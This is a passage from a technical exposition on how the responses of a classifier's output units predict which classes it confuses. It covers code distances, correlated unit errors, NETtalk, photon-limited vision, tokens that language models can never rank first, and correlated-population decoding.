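Explaining such errors requires the neurons' response profiles, which give each neuron's mean response to every digit, including those its label leaves out. The labelling step already measures these means, so the profiles take no extra work to compute.

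### Comparing two classes across all the units

One can start comparing two classes over the whole readout by looking at their on-off patterns. Yerrapati and colleagues mark each unit as on or off and collect all the patterns that the images of a digit produce. They present a theorem that an image belongs to a class exactly when its pattern is in that class's collection. This holds only if no two classes share a pattern. If fours and nines both produce the same pattern, a decoder that uses only the on-off patterns must misclassify some of those images, so it is useful to list the shared patterns and count how often each digit produces them.

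With many units, exact matches become rare, and a distance between the classes is more practical. Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, measure how often each neuron's activity exceeds 0.5 for each class. The distance between classes a and b is

Δ(a, b) = √Σ_i (P_i(a) − P_i(b))²,

where P_i(a) is the share of class-a images that activate neuron i. A small distance suggests that the network will confuse the two classes.

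For the readout units of a distributed code, Δ extends the Hamming distance. If every unit matches its target on every image, each term in the sum is 0 or 1, and Δ² is the Hamming distance between the codewords. In the six-unit code, the codewords for 4 and 5 differ only in the unit for a curve open to the left, so Δ would be 1. If that unit instead turns on for 80% of fives and 30% of fours, Δ falls to 0.5.

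Tian and colleagues included neurons from the whole network and grouped the images by predicted class so that the method would work without labels. If the images are labelled, it is better to group them by true class, because otherwise a 2 that the network mistakes for a 3 becomes part of the profile for 3. In a small network for ten classes of photographs, the rank correlation between the distance separating two classes and their confusion rate was −0.86, so closer classes tended to have higher error rates. A network with 100 classes confused 39 of the 49 closest pairs unusually often. A looser cutoff flagged 790 pairs, but only 206 of them were real confusions. The distance between two classes is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why a network mistakes one class for another more often than the reverse.

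One can also compare the units' weights instead of their activities. In a one-per-class code, the weights from the features to a class's unit form that class's readout vector. Thorat, Doerig and Kietzmann (2023), in *Characterising representation dynamics in recurrent neural networks for object recognition*, computed the cosine similarity of these vectors for 100 object classes, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Clustering the similarities produced groups that resembled the hierarchy of objects in the data. Misclassified images also carried traces of their true class, as their features pointed more towards the correct class's vector than towards the vectors of classes that the network had misread in the same way. However, this network revises its answer over ten steps, and the analysis covered only images that it eventually got right, so the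 finding may not hold for lasting errors.

In a distributed code, the weight vectors belong to units, and one has to build a vector for each class. With linear units and the inner-product decoder, the score for class c is

ω_c·(Wh + b) = (Wᵀω_c)·h + ω_c·b,

where the rows of W are the units' weight vectors and b holds their biases. The class vector is therefore Wᵀω_c, which adds the weight vectors of units that should be on for the class and subtracts those of units that should be off. The codewords for 4 and 5 differ only in the unit for a curve open to the left, so their class vectors differ by exactly twice that unit's weight vector. If that unit cannot separate fours from fives, the other five cannot help.

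Comparing activities does not always suggest the same confusions as comparing weights. In the 100-class network of Tian and colleagues, 22 of the 49 pairs with the closest readout vectors were real confusions, compared with 39 when pairs were chosen by activation probabilities. Readout vectors did better on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, where 1,591 of the closest 4,995 pairs were real confusions, compared with 1,073 for activation probabilities.

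Long training can make readout vectors less informative. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, describe a late stage of training called neural collapse, in which the features of each class gather tightly around their mean and the readout vectors spread out at equal angles. With ten classes, every pair of vectors then has a cosine of −1/9. The classifier may still confuse particular classes on test images, because the collapse concerns the features of the training images. Liu and colleagues track the collapse by the standard deviation of the cosines across all pairs of vectors. If it is close to zero, ranking pairs by similarity is not very informative.

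### Identifying a unit from its relations to the others

In some networks, the similarities between readout vectors are regular enough to identify which unit stands for which digit. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) trained 1,000 small digit networks in the standard way and another 1,000 with dropout, which switched off a random 20% of the hidden units during training. Each network had one output neuron per digit. Lässig then shuffled the output neurons and tried to identify each one using only the cosine similarities between their readout vectors.

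A separate neural network was trained to identify which digit each neuron responds to, using the similarity tables of 800 digit networks, and was then tested on 200 others. It was correct for about 25% of the neurons in digit networks with standard training and about 75% in those trained with dropout, compared with 10% by chance. The digit networks themselves were about equally accurate with and without dropout. The separate network's accuracy fell substantially when it was given only a neuron's own similarities to the other nine, without the similarities among those nine.

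Direct matching worked better. Lässig averaged the tables of five networks with known labels, tried all 3,628,800 orders of a new network's ten neurons, and chose the order that fitted the average best. This identified 38% of the neurons after standard training and all of them after training with dropout, though the test used only ten networks of each kind. After standard training, many wrong orders fitted almost as well as the right one.

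Lässig, who is interested in theories of consciousness, takes this as evidence that relations within a network can determine what a neuron represents. One objection is that the meaning comes from outside the network, through the method used to read the table. Lässig replies that the method finds existing structure and also works across networks with different hidden layers. The structure seems real and probably reflects which digits look alike. But both methods relied on other networks with known labels, without which nobody could tell from the table's angles which neuron stood for 4.

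The success rates also do not measure how selectively a neuron responds to its digit. The method could identify the neuron for 9 every time even if fours excited it strongly. Lässig suggests that dropout makes the neurons easier to identify because it forces similar classes to share features. If so, the best-identified neurons might well be ones that also respond to similar-looking digits. The study did not test distributed codes, where the method would have to identify a set of digits for each unit. Anyone with labelled images can read that set directly from the unit's response profile.

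## Predicting confusions from the units' responses

A response profile shows how often each unit's response falls on the wrong side of its target. Together with the code matrix, these error rates predict how often the classifier will confuse each pair of classes. One can then compare the prediction with the confusion matrix.

### Error rate and Hamming distance

The decoder rounds each unit's activity to 0 or 1 and picks the class with the nearest codeword. If the codewords for classes a and b differ in d positions, only the units at those positions affect the choice between a and b, because an error in any other unit adds one to the output string's distance from both codewords. When k of these d units err on an image of class a, the string differs from the codeword for a in k of the positions and from the codeword for b in the other d − k. Class b is therefore closer if more than half of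 the d units err, and the two classes tie if exactly half do.

Suppose each unit errs with probability p, independently of the others, and the decoder splits ties evenly. The chance that b beats a is then

P(d) = Σ_{k>d/2} C(d, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᵈ⁻ᵏ + ½ C(d, d/2) [p(1 − p)]^(d/2),

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of d, and the last term applies only when d is even. Coding theory often starts from the same assumptions. *Section 8.1 Error-Detecting and Correcting Codes*, from an open textbook, uses them for messages sent over a noisy line.

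With p = 0.1, a single differing unit gives an error rate of 10%. With two differing units, both err 1% of the time, and exactly one errs 18% of the time, which produces a tie. Half the ties go to b, so the error rate is again 10%. With three, at least two must err, which happens 2.8% of the time. With seven, at least four must err, and the rate drops to about 0.27%.

An even distance is no better than the odd distance just below it. At distance four, for example, the fourth unit can change the outcome only by turning a two-to-one majority into a tie. It does this equally often to correct and incorrect majorities, so the gains and losses cancel.

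In the six-unit digit code, 4 and 5 are only one unit apart, so the predicted rate is 10%. Dietterich and Bakiri also give a 15-unit code in which the same two digits are seven units apart, which would cut the rate to 0.27% if its units err no more often. They may well err more often, because they stand for arbitrary groups of digits instead of visible shapes, and such groups can be harder to learn.

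The formula compares only two classes, and a third can take some of the images, so P(d) is an upper limit on the rate of a confusion. A calculation over all 64 output strings of the six-unit code with p = 0.1 shows that about 8.2% of fours become fives, 7.6% become ones and 79% stay fours. The limits for all nine wrong digits add up to 38%, though only 21% of fours are misclassified, because one string can be closer to several wrong codewords than to the right one. With p = 0.01, the sum is 2.2% and the true figure is 2.0%. This agrees with the rule of thumb in *On the asymptotic accuracy of the union bound* that such sums are good estimates when errors are rare and loose when they are common.

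Real units also have different error rates, and averaging them is misleading at larger distances. Three units with rates of 1%, 1% and 28% have an average of 10%, but at a distance of three they give a confusion rate of only 0.56%, because at least one of the two 1% units has to err for a confusion to occur.

### When units err together

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Every unit whose value differs between two classes' codewords must distinguish those two classes, so an image of one class that looks like the other can make all of these units err at once. If they always err together, the classifier confuses the classes whenever they err, and the confusion rate returns to 10% regardless of the distance between the codewords.

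| Hamming distance | Independent errors | 2% of images mislead every differing unit | Units always err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 10% |
| 4 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 2.1% | 10% |

Each unit errs on 10% of images in all three columns. In the middle column, all the differing units err together on 2% of images, and the rest of their errors occur independently on the other images. At a distance of seven, these shared errors make the confusion almost eight times as common as it would be if all errors were independent. Adding more units could not bring the rate below 2%.

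Errors can coincide in even worse ways. For example, exactly four of the seven differing units could err on each of 17.5% of images, with a different four each time. Each unit would still err on only 10% of images, but the classifier would assign all of the 17.5% to the wrong class.

The code matrix can make shared errors more likely. Dietterich and Bakiri point out that two units with similar columns learn similar functions and so make similar mistakes. Units with opposite columns do too, because the learning algorithms in their experiments treat a group of classes and its complement alike. In the six-unit code, the columns for the vertical and horizontal lines differ for only two of the ten digits, 1 and 2.

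One can test how much shared errors matter in a trained classifier by shuffling each unit's activities separately among the images of one class, then decoding the shuffled strings. Shuffling preserves each unit's response profile but removes the correlations between units within that class. If the classifier confuses two classes more often on the real strings than on the shuffled ones, the units' errors on that pair tend to coincide.

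### Equal distances, unequal confusions

In a one-per-class code, each codeword contains a single 1, so any two codewords differ in exactly two positions. If distance alone determined confusions, the classifier would confuse all pairs of classes equally often. But Kalia's one-per-class digit network recognized 98% of ones and only 73% of sevens, and it read more than half of the misclassified sevens as 4.

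The unequal rates must come from the units' errors. Suppose the unit for class a fails to turn on for a share m of the images of a, and the unit for class b wrongly turns on for a share f of them. By the same reasoning as before, the chance that b beats a is the average, (m + f)/2. Since m is the same for every wrong class, differences in this chance come from f. If sevens are misclassified as 4 more often than as 6, it is probably because they turn on the unit for 4 more often than the unit for 6.

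How often a is mistaken for b also depends on whether the two errors occur on the same images. If the unit for a stays off and no other unit turns on, all ten digits tie and b gets a tenth of those images. If the unit for b also turns on, b gets them all. With m = f = 0.1 and the other eight units silent, b gets 6.4% of the images of a when the errors are independent and 10% when they always coincide.

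Most one-per-class classifiers pick the most active unit without rounding, which makes exact ties rare. The confusion then depends on how often the unit for b is more active than the unit for a, and therefore on how much their activities overlap.

### NETtalk with one unit per phoneme

NETtalk can be used to test this, because its developers tried more than one output code. In the version with 26 output units for features of speech, similar sounds have similar codewords, so the code itself could explain why the network confuses them. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, studied a version with 55 output units, one per phoneme. The decoder picked the phoneme whose target was closest to the output, which for these codewords is the phoneme with the most active unit.

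The network had a hidden layer of 80 units and was trained on about 16,000 dictionary words. On 1,000 new words, it got 90% of the phonemes right. Rosenberg recorded its outputs for 48 phonemes in a confusion matrix, then clustered the phonemes by how similar their rows were.

Most pairs of phonemes were rarely confused, but four pairs of consonants were confused more often: the "th" sounds of "this" and "thin", the "n" sounds of "net" and "button", the "x" sounds of "excess" and "examine", and the "g" of "gin" with the "s" of "leisure". The version with feature units also confused the two "th" sounds, but here their codewords are as far apart as any others, so a short distance between codewords cannot fully explain the confusion.

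The network made more errors on vowels, which formed three loose groups. The first contained the vowels of "beat", "bit" and "bet", which speakers form with the tongue towards the front of the mouth. The second contained those of "boot" and "book", formed with the tongue high and towards the back. The third contained vowels formed with the tongue lower, such as those of "father", "caught" and "bat".

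Rosenberg then looked for the same structure in the hidden layer. He averaged the activity of the 80 hidden units over all the correct answers for each phoneme and clustered the averages. Vowels and consonants separated almost perfectly. The vowels then split by how far forward the tongue was, and then by its height. Most consonants grouped by the letter that usually spells them, so the first sounds of "thin", "this", "chin", "shin" and "test" grouped together under "t".

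To measure the match, Rosenberg reduced the similarities between ten vowels to a few factors, then used these factors to predict each vowel's tongue position and height, as given in a standard chart. He did this for similarities based on the hidden activity, the confusions and the dictionary spellings.

| Data used for the prediction | Tongue position (r) | Tongue height (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activity | 0.96 | 0.96 |
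| Confusions | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Spelling | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Both correlations for the confusions look high but narrowly missed statistical significance. The regression used four factors to predict only ten values, and four factors of pure noise would give a correlation of around 0.67 on average. The factors themselves were also uncertain because errors on vowels were sparse. The match with hidden activity is much better supported, but Rosenberg compared the hidden activity and the confusions each with the chart, which links them to each other only indirectly. The study is therefore good evidence that similar vowels produced similar activity inside the network, but weaker evidence that this similarity predicts the errors.

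Nobody had told the network anything about tongues. Rosenberg traced the pattern to English spelling, as the share of each vowel's occurrences spelled with each letter shows:

| Vowel | a | e | i | o | u | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f**a**ther | 32.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 66.7% | 0% | 0% |
| c**au**ght | 42.4% | 0% | 0% | 57.6% | 0% | 0% |
| b**oo**t | 0% | 3.7% | 0% | 45.7% | 50.5% | 0% |
| b**oo**k | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
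| b**ea**t | 0% | 35.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 0% | 39.1% |
| b**i**t | 2.1% | 17.9% | 76.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| b**a**t | 99.9% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The vowels of "boot" and "book" have almost the same spellings, so the letter in the middle of the network's window excites both of their units. The network has to rely almost entirely on the neighbouring letters to tell them apart. The vowel of "bat" shares almost no spellings with that of "book", so the middle letter rarely excites both of their units.

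Spelling also accounts for three of the four confused pairs of consonants. It explains the fourth pair, the sounds in "gin" and "leisure", less well, although "g" spells the second sound in words like "beige". Spelling also predicts tongue height poorly, with a correlation of 0.79 that was not significant. Rosenberg suggests that the network may need several letters to determine a vowel's height, while one letter is often enough for its position.

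### Repeated trials of the same image

A confusion matrix usually mixes two kinds of variation. Images of a class differ from each other, and the units may respond differently each time they receive the same image. In *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference*, Ma, Laydevant and colleagues (2026) isolated the second kind by showing a classifier the same image 30 times in very weak light.

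Their device recognizes ten kinds of clothing. It shines a series of learned light patterns through a picture, and after each one a detector records whether any light arrived. If a pattern lets through λ photons on average, the detector registers light with probability

1 − e^(−λ).

With ten patterns, the detector caught an average of 4.9 photons per picture, or about half a photon per pattern. At that level, it registers light in 39% of trials. If a pattern let through 0.7 photons for a coat and 0.5 for a shirt, the detector would register light in 50% of trials for the coat and 39% for the shirt, so a single reading would do little to distinguish them. A small neural network combines the readings into a score for each of the ten garments, so the final layer again has one unit per class.

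With 16 patterns, the device was right 77.2% of the time. Over 30 trials of one image of trousers, the score for trousers was consistently high and the other nine stayed near zero. For one image of a shirt, "shirt" had the highest score in most trials, but "coat" and "pullover" received noticeable scores. In six trials that the paper shows in detail, the answer was "shirt" five times and "coat" once. Scores also spread between the classes for images of coats and pullovers, and for images of sandals, sneakers and ankle boots.

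The full confusion matrix, built from 30 trials of each of 200 images, had the same groups. But its 6,000 answers come from only about 20 different images per garment, so it is less reliable than its size suggests.

The detector's errors in this experiment are close to independent, because the device shows its patterns one after another and, for a given picture, the chance arrival of a photon under one pattern does not affect the next reading. The confusions were still very unequal, so shared noise in the readings is not needed to produce them. A shirt and a coat can be confused simply because they let similar amounts of light through many of the patterns.

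Using more patterns raised accuracy more than repeating readings of the same ones. Six patterns read five times each, 30 readings in total, gave an accuracy of 72.5%. With 24 patterns read once each, accuracy was 79.4%, and with 32 it was 82.1%. Repeated readings average out photon noise, but they cannot make up for it if none of the six patterns distinguishes two garments well. Shirts, coats, pullovers and T-shirts needed the most patterns to separate.

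### Classes that can never win

So far, every class has had some chance of winning. In a one-per-class code with fewer features than classes, this may not be true. Let the score for class c be w_c·h, where h is the list of features and w_c the weights of that class's unit. Suppose the weights of one class are a weighted average of the others' weights:

w_t = Σ α_j w_j, with every α_j ≥ 0 and Σ α_j = 1.

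If a class's weight vector is an average of other classes' weight vectors, its score is the same average of their scores and cannot exceed the largest of them. For example, three classes with weights (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0) have scores of 3h₁, 3h₂ and 0. A fourth class with weights (1, 1) scores h₁ + h₂, which is the average of those three scores. It can tie with the others when all the scores are equal, but no image can give it a higher score than all of them. Its weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the other weight vectors, which is the shape they span.

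A classifier with ten classes needs at least nine features to guarantee, for almost any choice of weights, that every class can get the highest score. With fewer features, some classes may never get it, but a suitable choice of weights avoids this. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two features are enough for any number of classes. The proof places the weight vectors at different points on a circle, so that features pointing along one class's vector give that class the highest score.

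Some pairs of classes on the circle are easier to confuse than others. With ten evenly spaced vectors of length 1, an image that points exactly along one of them gives that class a score of 1, its two neighbours 0.81 and the opposite class −1. Ten vectors can be equally far apart only if there are at least nine features. As a layer narrows, some confusions can therefore become more likely than others long before any class becomes impossible to predict. With 1,000 classes on the circle, the two neighbours would score only 0.00002 less than the top class, so almost any noise would change the answer.

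Language models are the natural place to look for classes that can never get the highest score, because they choose between tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) using far fewer features. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched 150 models for such classes. For each token, their method first searches for features that give it the highest score, starting from the token's own weight vector. Whenever another token scores higher, the method reflects the features across the boundary between the two tokens. If this fails, the method uses linear programming, which is slower but either finds suitable features or proves that none exist.

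Grivas and colleagues found tokens that could never be the top prediction in 13 of the 150 models. All 13 were translation models from the same family, and none of the seven language models had any such tokens. Nearly all the affected tokens were rare fragments or odd characters, so they expected little effect on the translations. Training may not be needed to avoid the problem, since they expected no such tokens with 10,000 classes and random weights beyond about 30 features.

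Newer evidence is more mixed. *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (Pappalardo, 2026) found no silenced tokens in GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B or Llama-3.1-70B at full precision, but found 2,233 in the output layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Of these, 2,212 had exactly the same weights as another token, so, like 0 and 8 in the six-unit code, they could share the top score but never hold it alone.

Rounding a model's weights to save memory can create more tokens that the model can never rank first. When Pappalardo rounded the weights of Llama-3.2-1B to 8 bits, between 160 and 284 tokens could no longer be ranked first, depending on the rounding method. Most were reserved tokens that ordinary text does not use. None of the affected tokens was the correct next token at any of 32 million positions in Wikipedia text.

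Coarser rounding did more damage. One way of rounding GPT-2's weights to 3 bits left the model unable to choose 175 tokens, 70 of them numbers, including single digits. In 400 documents, Pappalardo found 52 places where the original model chose the correct digit and the rounded model could not have. Rounding this coarse ruins GPT-2's predictions in general, but the example shows that the lost classes can include common ones.

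Distributed codes have a similar limit. *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (2023) explains that when a layer has fewer features than yes-or-no units, only some on-off patterns can occur. Suppose the six units of the digit code received only two features and had no biases. Each unit would switch on or off at a straight line through the origin. Six such lines cut the plane into at most 12 wedges, so at most 12 of the 64 patterns could occur.

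These 12 patterns form six pairs of opposites, because crossing to the other side of the origin flips every unit. The code has nine different codewords, and only those for 5 and 6 are opposites, so at least two of the nine could never appear. The classifier could still choose the digits with those codewords if the units produced a pattern closer to their codewords than to any other, but at least one unit would be wrong every time. Biases would raise the maximum to 22 patterns. With six or more features and no redundant units, all 64 patterns are possible, so if a codeword never appears, there must be another cause.

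## Separating a pair of classes with several units

In a binary code where every class has a different codeword, any two codewords differ in at least one position. If the units output their target values, the unit at that position separates the two classes on its own. In the six-unit digit code, for example, the closed-curve unit is on for 9 and off for 7. A person who compares response profiles and concludes that no single unit distinguishes two confused classes can therefore be literally right only if some units miss their target values.

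The phrase must therefore mean one of four other things:

- No unit belongs to one class only, although the pattern over the units does.
- Each unit gives only weak evidence.
- One unit has the same mean response to both classes but helps by cancelling variation that it shares with another.
- The classes differ only in how the units' responses go together.

In the examples below, the two classes are equally common. Wherever d′ appears, the responses in both classes follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions) with the same spread.

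### Units that belong to no class

Suppose the units of the six-unit code are perfect and all ten digits are equally common. If the closed-curve unit is on, the digit is 0, 6, 8 or 9, so a guess of 9 is right 25% of the time. If the diagonal-line unit is on as well, only 6 and 9 remain, and the guess is right half the time. If both of those units are on and the unit for a curve open to the right is off, the digit must be 9. Identifying a 9 among all ten digits therefore takes three units, though one is enough to tell it from a 7. Needing several units to identify a class is normal in a distributed code and doesn't explain why a classifier confuses a particular pair.

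The digit network of Yerrapati and colleagues has a similar arrangement before its output layer. In their September 2026 study, they examined the weights from the last 16 hidden units to the ten outputs. They found that each digit had its own mix of units that supported or suppressed it, and that the network did not rely on any single hidden unit. Unit 1 supported 9 and strongly suppressed 6, while units 2 and 3 supported 6 and suppressed 9.

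The choice between 6 and 9 therefore uses at least three hidden units, but one of them might be enough on its own. A large weight does little to separate the two digits if the unit's activity is about the same for both, and the study did not measure confusions or switch units off.

### Weak evidence from many units

A unit with its threshold halfway between the two means classifies a fraction Φ(d′/2) of the images correctly, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. A unit with a d′ of 0.5 is right 60% of the time, not much better than guessing.

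Now add up the activities of nine such units, each with a spread of 1. The means of the two sums differ by 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. If the units vary independently, the spread of the sum is only √9 = 3, because their random deviations partly cancel. The sum has a d′ of 1.5, and accuracy rises to 77%. For independent units in general, the squares add up:

d′² = d′₁² + d′₂² + … + d′ₙ².

Reaching 90% accuracy would take 27 units with a d′ of 0.5, and 99% would take 87.

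In *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) give an example with two variables that each have a d′ of 2. Either variable alone gives an accuracy of 84%, and their sum gives 92%. The variables look redundant because they have the same distribution within each class, but averaging them reduces the noise.

Shared variation limits this gain. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021), in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, derive the effect for n identical neurons with the same correlation c between every two of them. If each has a discriminability of d′₁, the sum has

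d′² = n d′₁² / (1 + (n − 1)c).

If the nine units above have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, their combined d′ is 1.12 and their accuracy is 71%. Adding more units of the same kind cannot raise accuracy above 79%, which is barely more than nine independent units achieve. In an example by Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke, each neuron has a d′ of 1 and the correlation is also 0.1. A hundred of these neurons have a d′² of 9, compared with 100 if they were independent, and a thousand have a d′² of only 10.

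Two units tuned alike often add little to each other because their responses are correlated. Suppose each has a d′ of 1, which gives an accuracy of 69%. If they were independent, using both would raise accuracy to 76%. With a correlation of 0.8, it would rise only to 70%. Readout units that receive the same features through similar weights are likely to be strongly correlated.

### A unit that helps without distinguishing the classes

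Correlated units can also help each other a great deal. To see when, write Δ for the list of differences between the two classes' mean responses, with one entry per unit, and Σ for the matrix of variances and covariances within a class. A decoder that gives the units weights v has

d′ = |v·Δ| / √(vᵀΣv).

This is the earlier formula for a unit that reads features, now applied to a decoder that reads units. The best weights are v = Σ⁻¹Δ, a rule that statisticians call Fisher's linear discriminant. Substituting them makes the numerator ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ and the denominator its square root, so

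d′² = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ.

Suppose one unit's mean response is 1 higher for nines than for fours, while a second unit's mean response is the same for both digits. Both units respond more when the pen is thick. Within each class, each unit's response has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. Used alone, the first unit classifies 69% of the digits correctly and the second 50%.

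The best rule subtracts 0.8 times the activity of the pen unit from the activity of the other. The difference between the classes stays at 1, because the pen unit has the same mean for both. The variance falls from 1 to

1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36.

The spread is then 0.6, d′ is 1/0.6 = 1.67, and accuracy rises to 80%. The pen unit helps because it shows how much of the other unit's activity comes from pen thickness. Guyon and Elisseeff constructed a similar example, in which a variable that is useless by itself improves the separation when combined with another.

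For two units with a spread of 1, mean differences δ₁ and δ₂, and correlation c, the formula becomes

d′² = (δ₁² + δ₂² − 2cδ₁δ₂) / (1 − c²).

| Mean differences | Correlation | Best d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one unit only) | – | 1.00 | 69% |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 76% |
| 1 and 1 | 0.8 | 1.05 | 70% |
| 1 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 69% |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 69% |
| 1 and 0 | 0.8 | 1.67 | 80% |
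| 1 and −1 | 0.8 | 3.16 | 94% |

The two units in the last row have opposite preferences, so the difference between their activities doubles the signal and removes most of the shared variation. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb, which Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke call the sign rule, that positive correlation tends to help when two neurons have opposite preferences and to harm when they have the same one.

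In the row for 1 and 0.8, the second unit is fairly good on its own but adds nothing to its partner, whereas a unit with no mean difference adds 11 percentage points. The best weight on the additional unit is proportional to δ₂ − cδ₁, which is zero when its mean difference is c times its partner's. Ranking units by their individual d′ can therefore pick the wrong partner.

No choice of weights can remove variation that looks exactly like a change of class. For example, some fours look partly like nines and may shift every unit's response towards its mean for 9. *Neural population coding* (Panzeri, Macke and colleagues, 2015) describes the equivalent in the brain, called differential correlations. If differences between images of the same digit spread the responses along the line between the two class means, with a standard deviation of half the distance between them, d′ cannot exceed 2 and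 accuracy cannot exceed 84%, however many units the decoder reads.

### Classes that differ only in the joint pattern

Suppose two units produce the patterns 11 and 00 equally often for class A, and 10 and 01 equally often for class B. Each unit is on for half the images of either class, so neither unit alone can separate the classes better than chance. But a rule that picks A when the units match and B when they differ is always right.

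A linear rule, which adds up weighted activities and compares the total with a threshold, is right at most 75% of the time. For any weights, the totals for 11 and 00 add up to the same number as the totals for 10 and 01, so both A totals cannot lie above the threshold while both B totals lie below it. A linear rule reaches 75% by getting three of the four patterns right, for instance by picking A only when both units are on.

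Guyon and Elisseeff use the XOR problem, a standard example in the history of neural networks, to show that two variables that are useless individually can be useful together. A milder form of the problem can occur when activities vary continuously. Suppose two units have the same means and spreads for both classes, but their activities have a correlation of 0.8 for class A and −0.8 for class B. A rule that chooses class A when both activities are on the same side of their means, and class B otherwise, is right about 80% of the time, whereas the best linear rule is right 62% of the time.

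Whether a decoder needs a nonlinear rule depends on which units it can read. Yerrapati and colleagues work through a small network that solves XOR with two hidden units. The first turns on if at least one input is on, and the second turns on only if both are. Subtracting the second unit's activity from the first's gives 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match, so a linear rule is enough for a decoder that reads these units. Panzeri and colleagues describe a similar advantage of neurons that nonlinearly combine several properties of a stimulus.

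Most classifiers rely on their earlier layers to make a pair of classes linearly separable. In the digit network of Yerrapati and colleagues, the output layer adds up weighted activities, so the network can separate two digits only by differences that a linear rule can detect in the last 16 hidden units. The nearest-codeword decoder has the same limitation. With one codeword per class, its choice between two classes depends on a weighted sum of the activities, or of the rounded activities in hard decoding, so it would miss a difference that lies only in whether units agree with each other.

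A code with one target pattern per class is not designed to produce such responses. They are more plausible in units trained without labels, for example when people write each of two digits in two styles.

### Testing which case applies

Researchers can find out which case applies by comparing three rules on a test set of images from the two classes: a threshold on the best single unit, a linear rule on all the units, and a nonlinear rule, such as a small neural network. They choose the unit and its threshold, and fit the other two rules, on a separate training set from the same classes.

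The next step is to shuffle each unit's activities within each class, separately in the training and test sets, and then refit the rules. The earlier test of whether units err together also shuffled activities within each class, but it kept the decoder fixed. Refitting is necessary here because the aim is to find how much any rule could extract without the shared variation. Averaging over a few dozen shuffles reduces the effect of accidental correlations.

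With plenty of images, the examples would give these results:

| Example | Best single unit | Linear rule | Nonlinear rule | Best rule after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 9, perfect units | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nine independent units with d′ = 0.5 | 60% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Two units tuned alike, correlation 0.8 | 69% | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| One unit cancels another's variation | 69% | 80% | 80% | 69% |
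| Units agree for A, disagree for B | 50% | 75% | 100% | 50% |

If several units separate the classes better than the best single unit and shuffling makes no difference, the units are probably each adding weak evidence. If a linear rule gets worse after shuffling, this suggests that the units cancel each other's variation. If only the nonlinear rule does well and its advantage disappears after shuffling, the classes differ in the units' joint pattern. Several of these effects can occur in the same classifier, and a gain from one can hide a loss from another.

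A nonlinear rule can also outperform a linear one because of a single unit. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke describe a neuron whose responses to two stimuli have the same mean but different spreads. If the spread for one class is three times as large, a single threshold classifies at most 62% of responses correctly, while two thresholds, with the middle range assigned to the less variable class, classify 74% correctly. The single-unit rule should therefore be allowed two thresholds. Shuffling also helps here, because it leaves this single-unit advantage intact.

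Small samples distort the comparison because d′² calculated from measured means and covariances is too high on average. Chance differences between the means count as signal. *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations* (Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues, 2015) corrects this bias in an equivalent formula for two slightly different stimuli. With N units and T images of each class, the correction multiplies the measured d′² by (2T − N − 3)/(2T − 2) and then subtracts 2N/T.

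If ten units don't distinguish the classes at all and there are 100 images of each class, the uncorrected formula gives an average d′² of 0.21, which would mean an accuracy of 59%. The correction brings the average to zero. It assumes Gaussian responses and works best with more images per class than units.

Accuracy on a test set instead underestimates how well the classes can be separated, because a rule fitted to few images has imperfect weights. In simulations with 50 neurons and 250 trials per stimulus, Kanitscheider and colleagues found a typical error of 11% for the corrected formula and 24% for a decoder tested on separate data. The decoder needed 1,000 trials to match the formula. Nonlinear rules usually need even more data, so if one does no better than a linear rule on a few hundred images, that is weak evidence that the classes don't differ in their joint pattern.

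### When a decoder ignores shared variation

Kanitscheider and colleagues distinguish two uses of shuffled data. Fitting and testing a decoder on shuffled responses measures how well the units would separate the classes without shared variation. Fitting it on shuffled responses and testing it on real ones measures how well it does when it ignores the shared variation in the real responses.

Two tests of whether the correlation between units matters can give very different results. Suppose two units have mean differences of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. In the first test, the best linear rule is right 71% of the time on both the real and the shuffled responses, so the correlation seems not to matter. In the second, a decoder is fitted on shuffled responses and tested on the real ones. It weights the units in proportion to their mean differences and is right only 67% of the time, which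 is worse than using the better unit alone (69%).

The same failure occurs in the retina. Ruda, Zylberberg and Field (2020), in *Ignoring correlated activity causes a failure of retinal population codes*, recorded retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain, in pieces of rat retina. They used groups of neighbouring cells to reconstruct the changing brightness of one square in a flickering checkerboard. In light like daylight, a decoder that accounted for correlations between the cells extracted 22% more information than one that treated the cells as independent. The gain rose to 105% in light like moonlight, when the shared variation was stronger.

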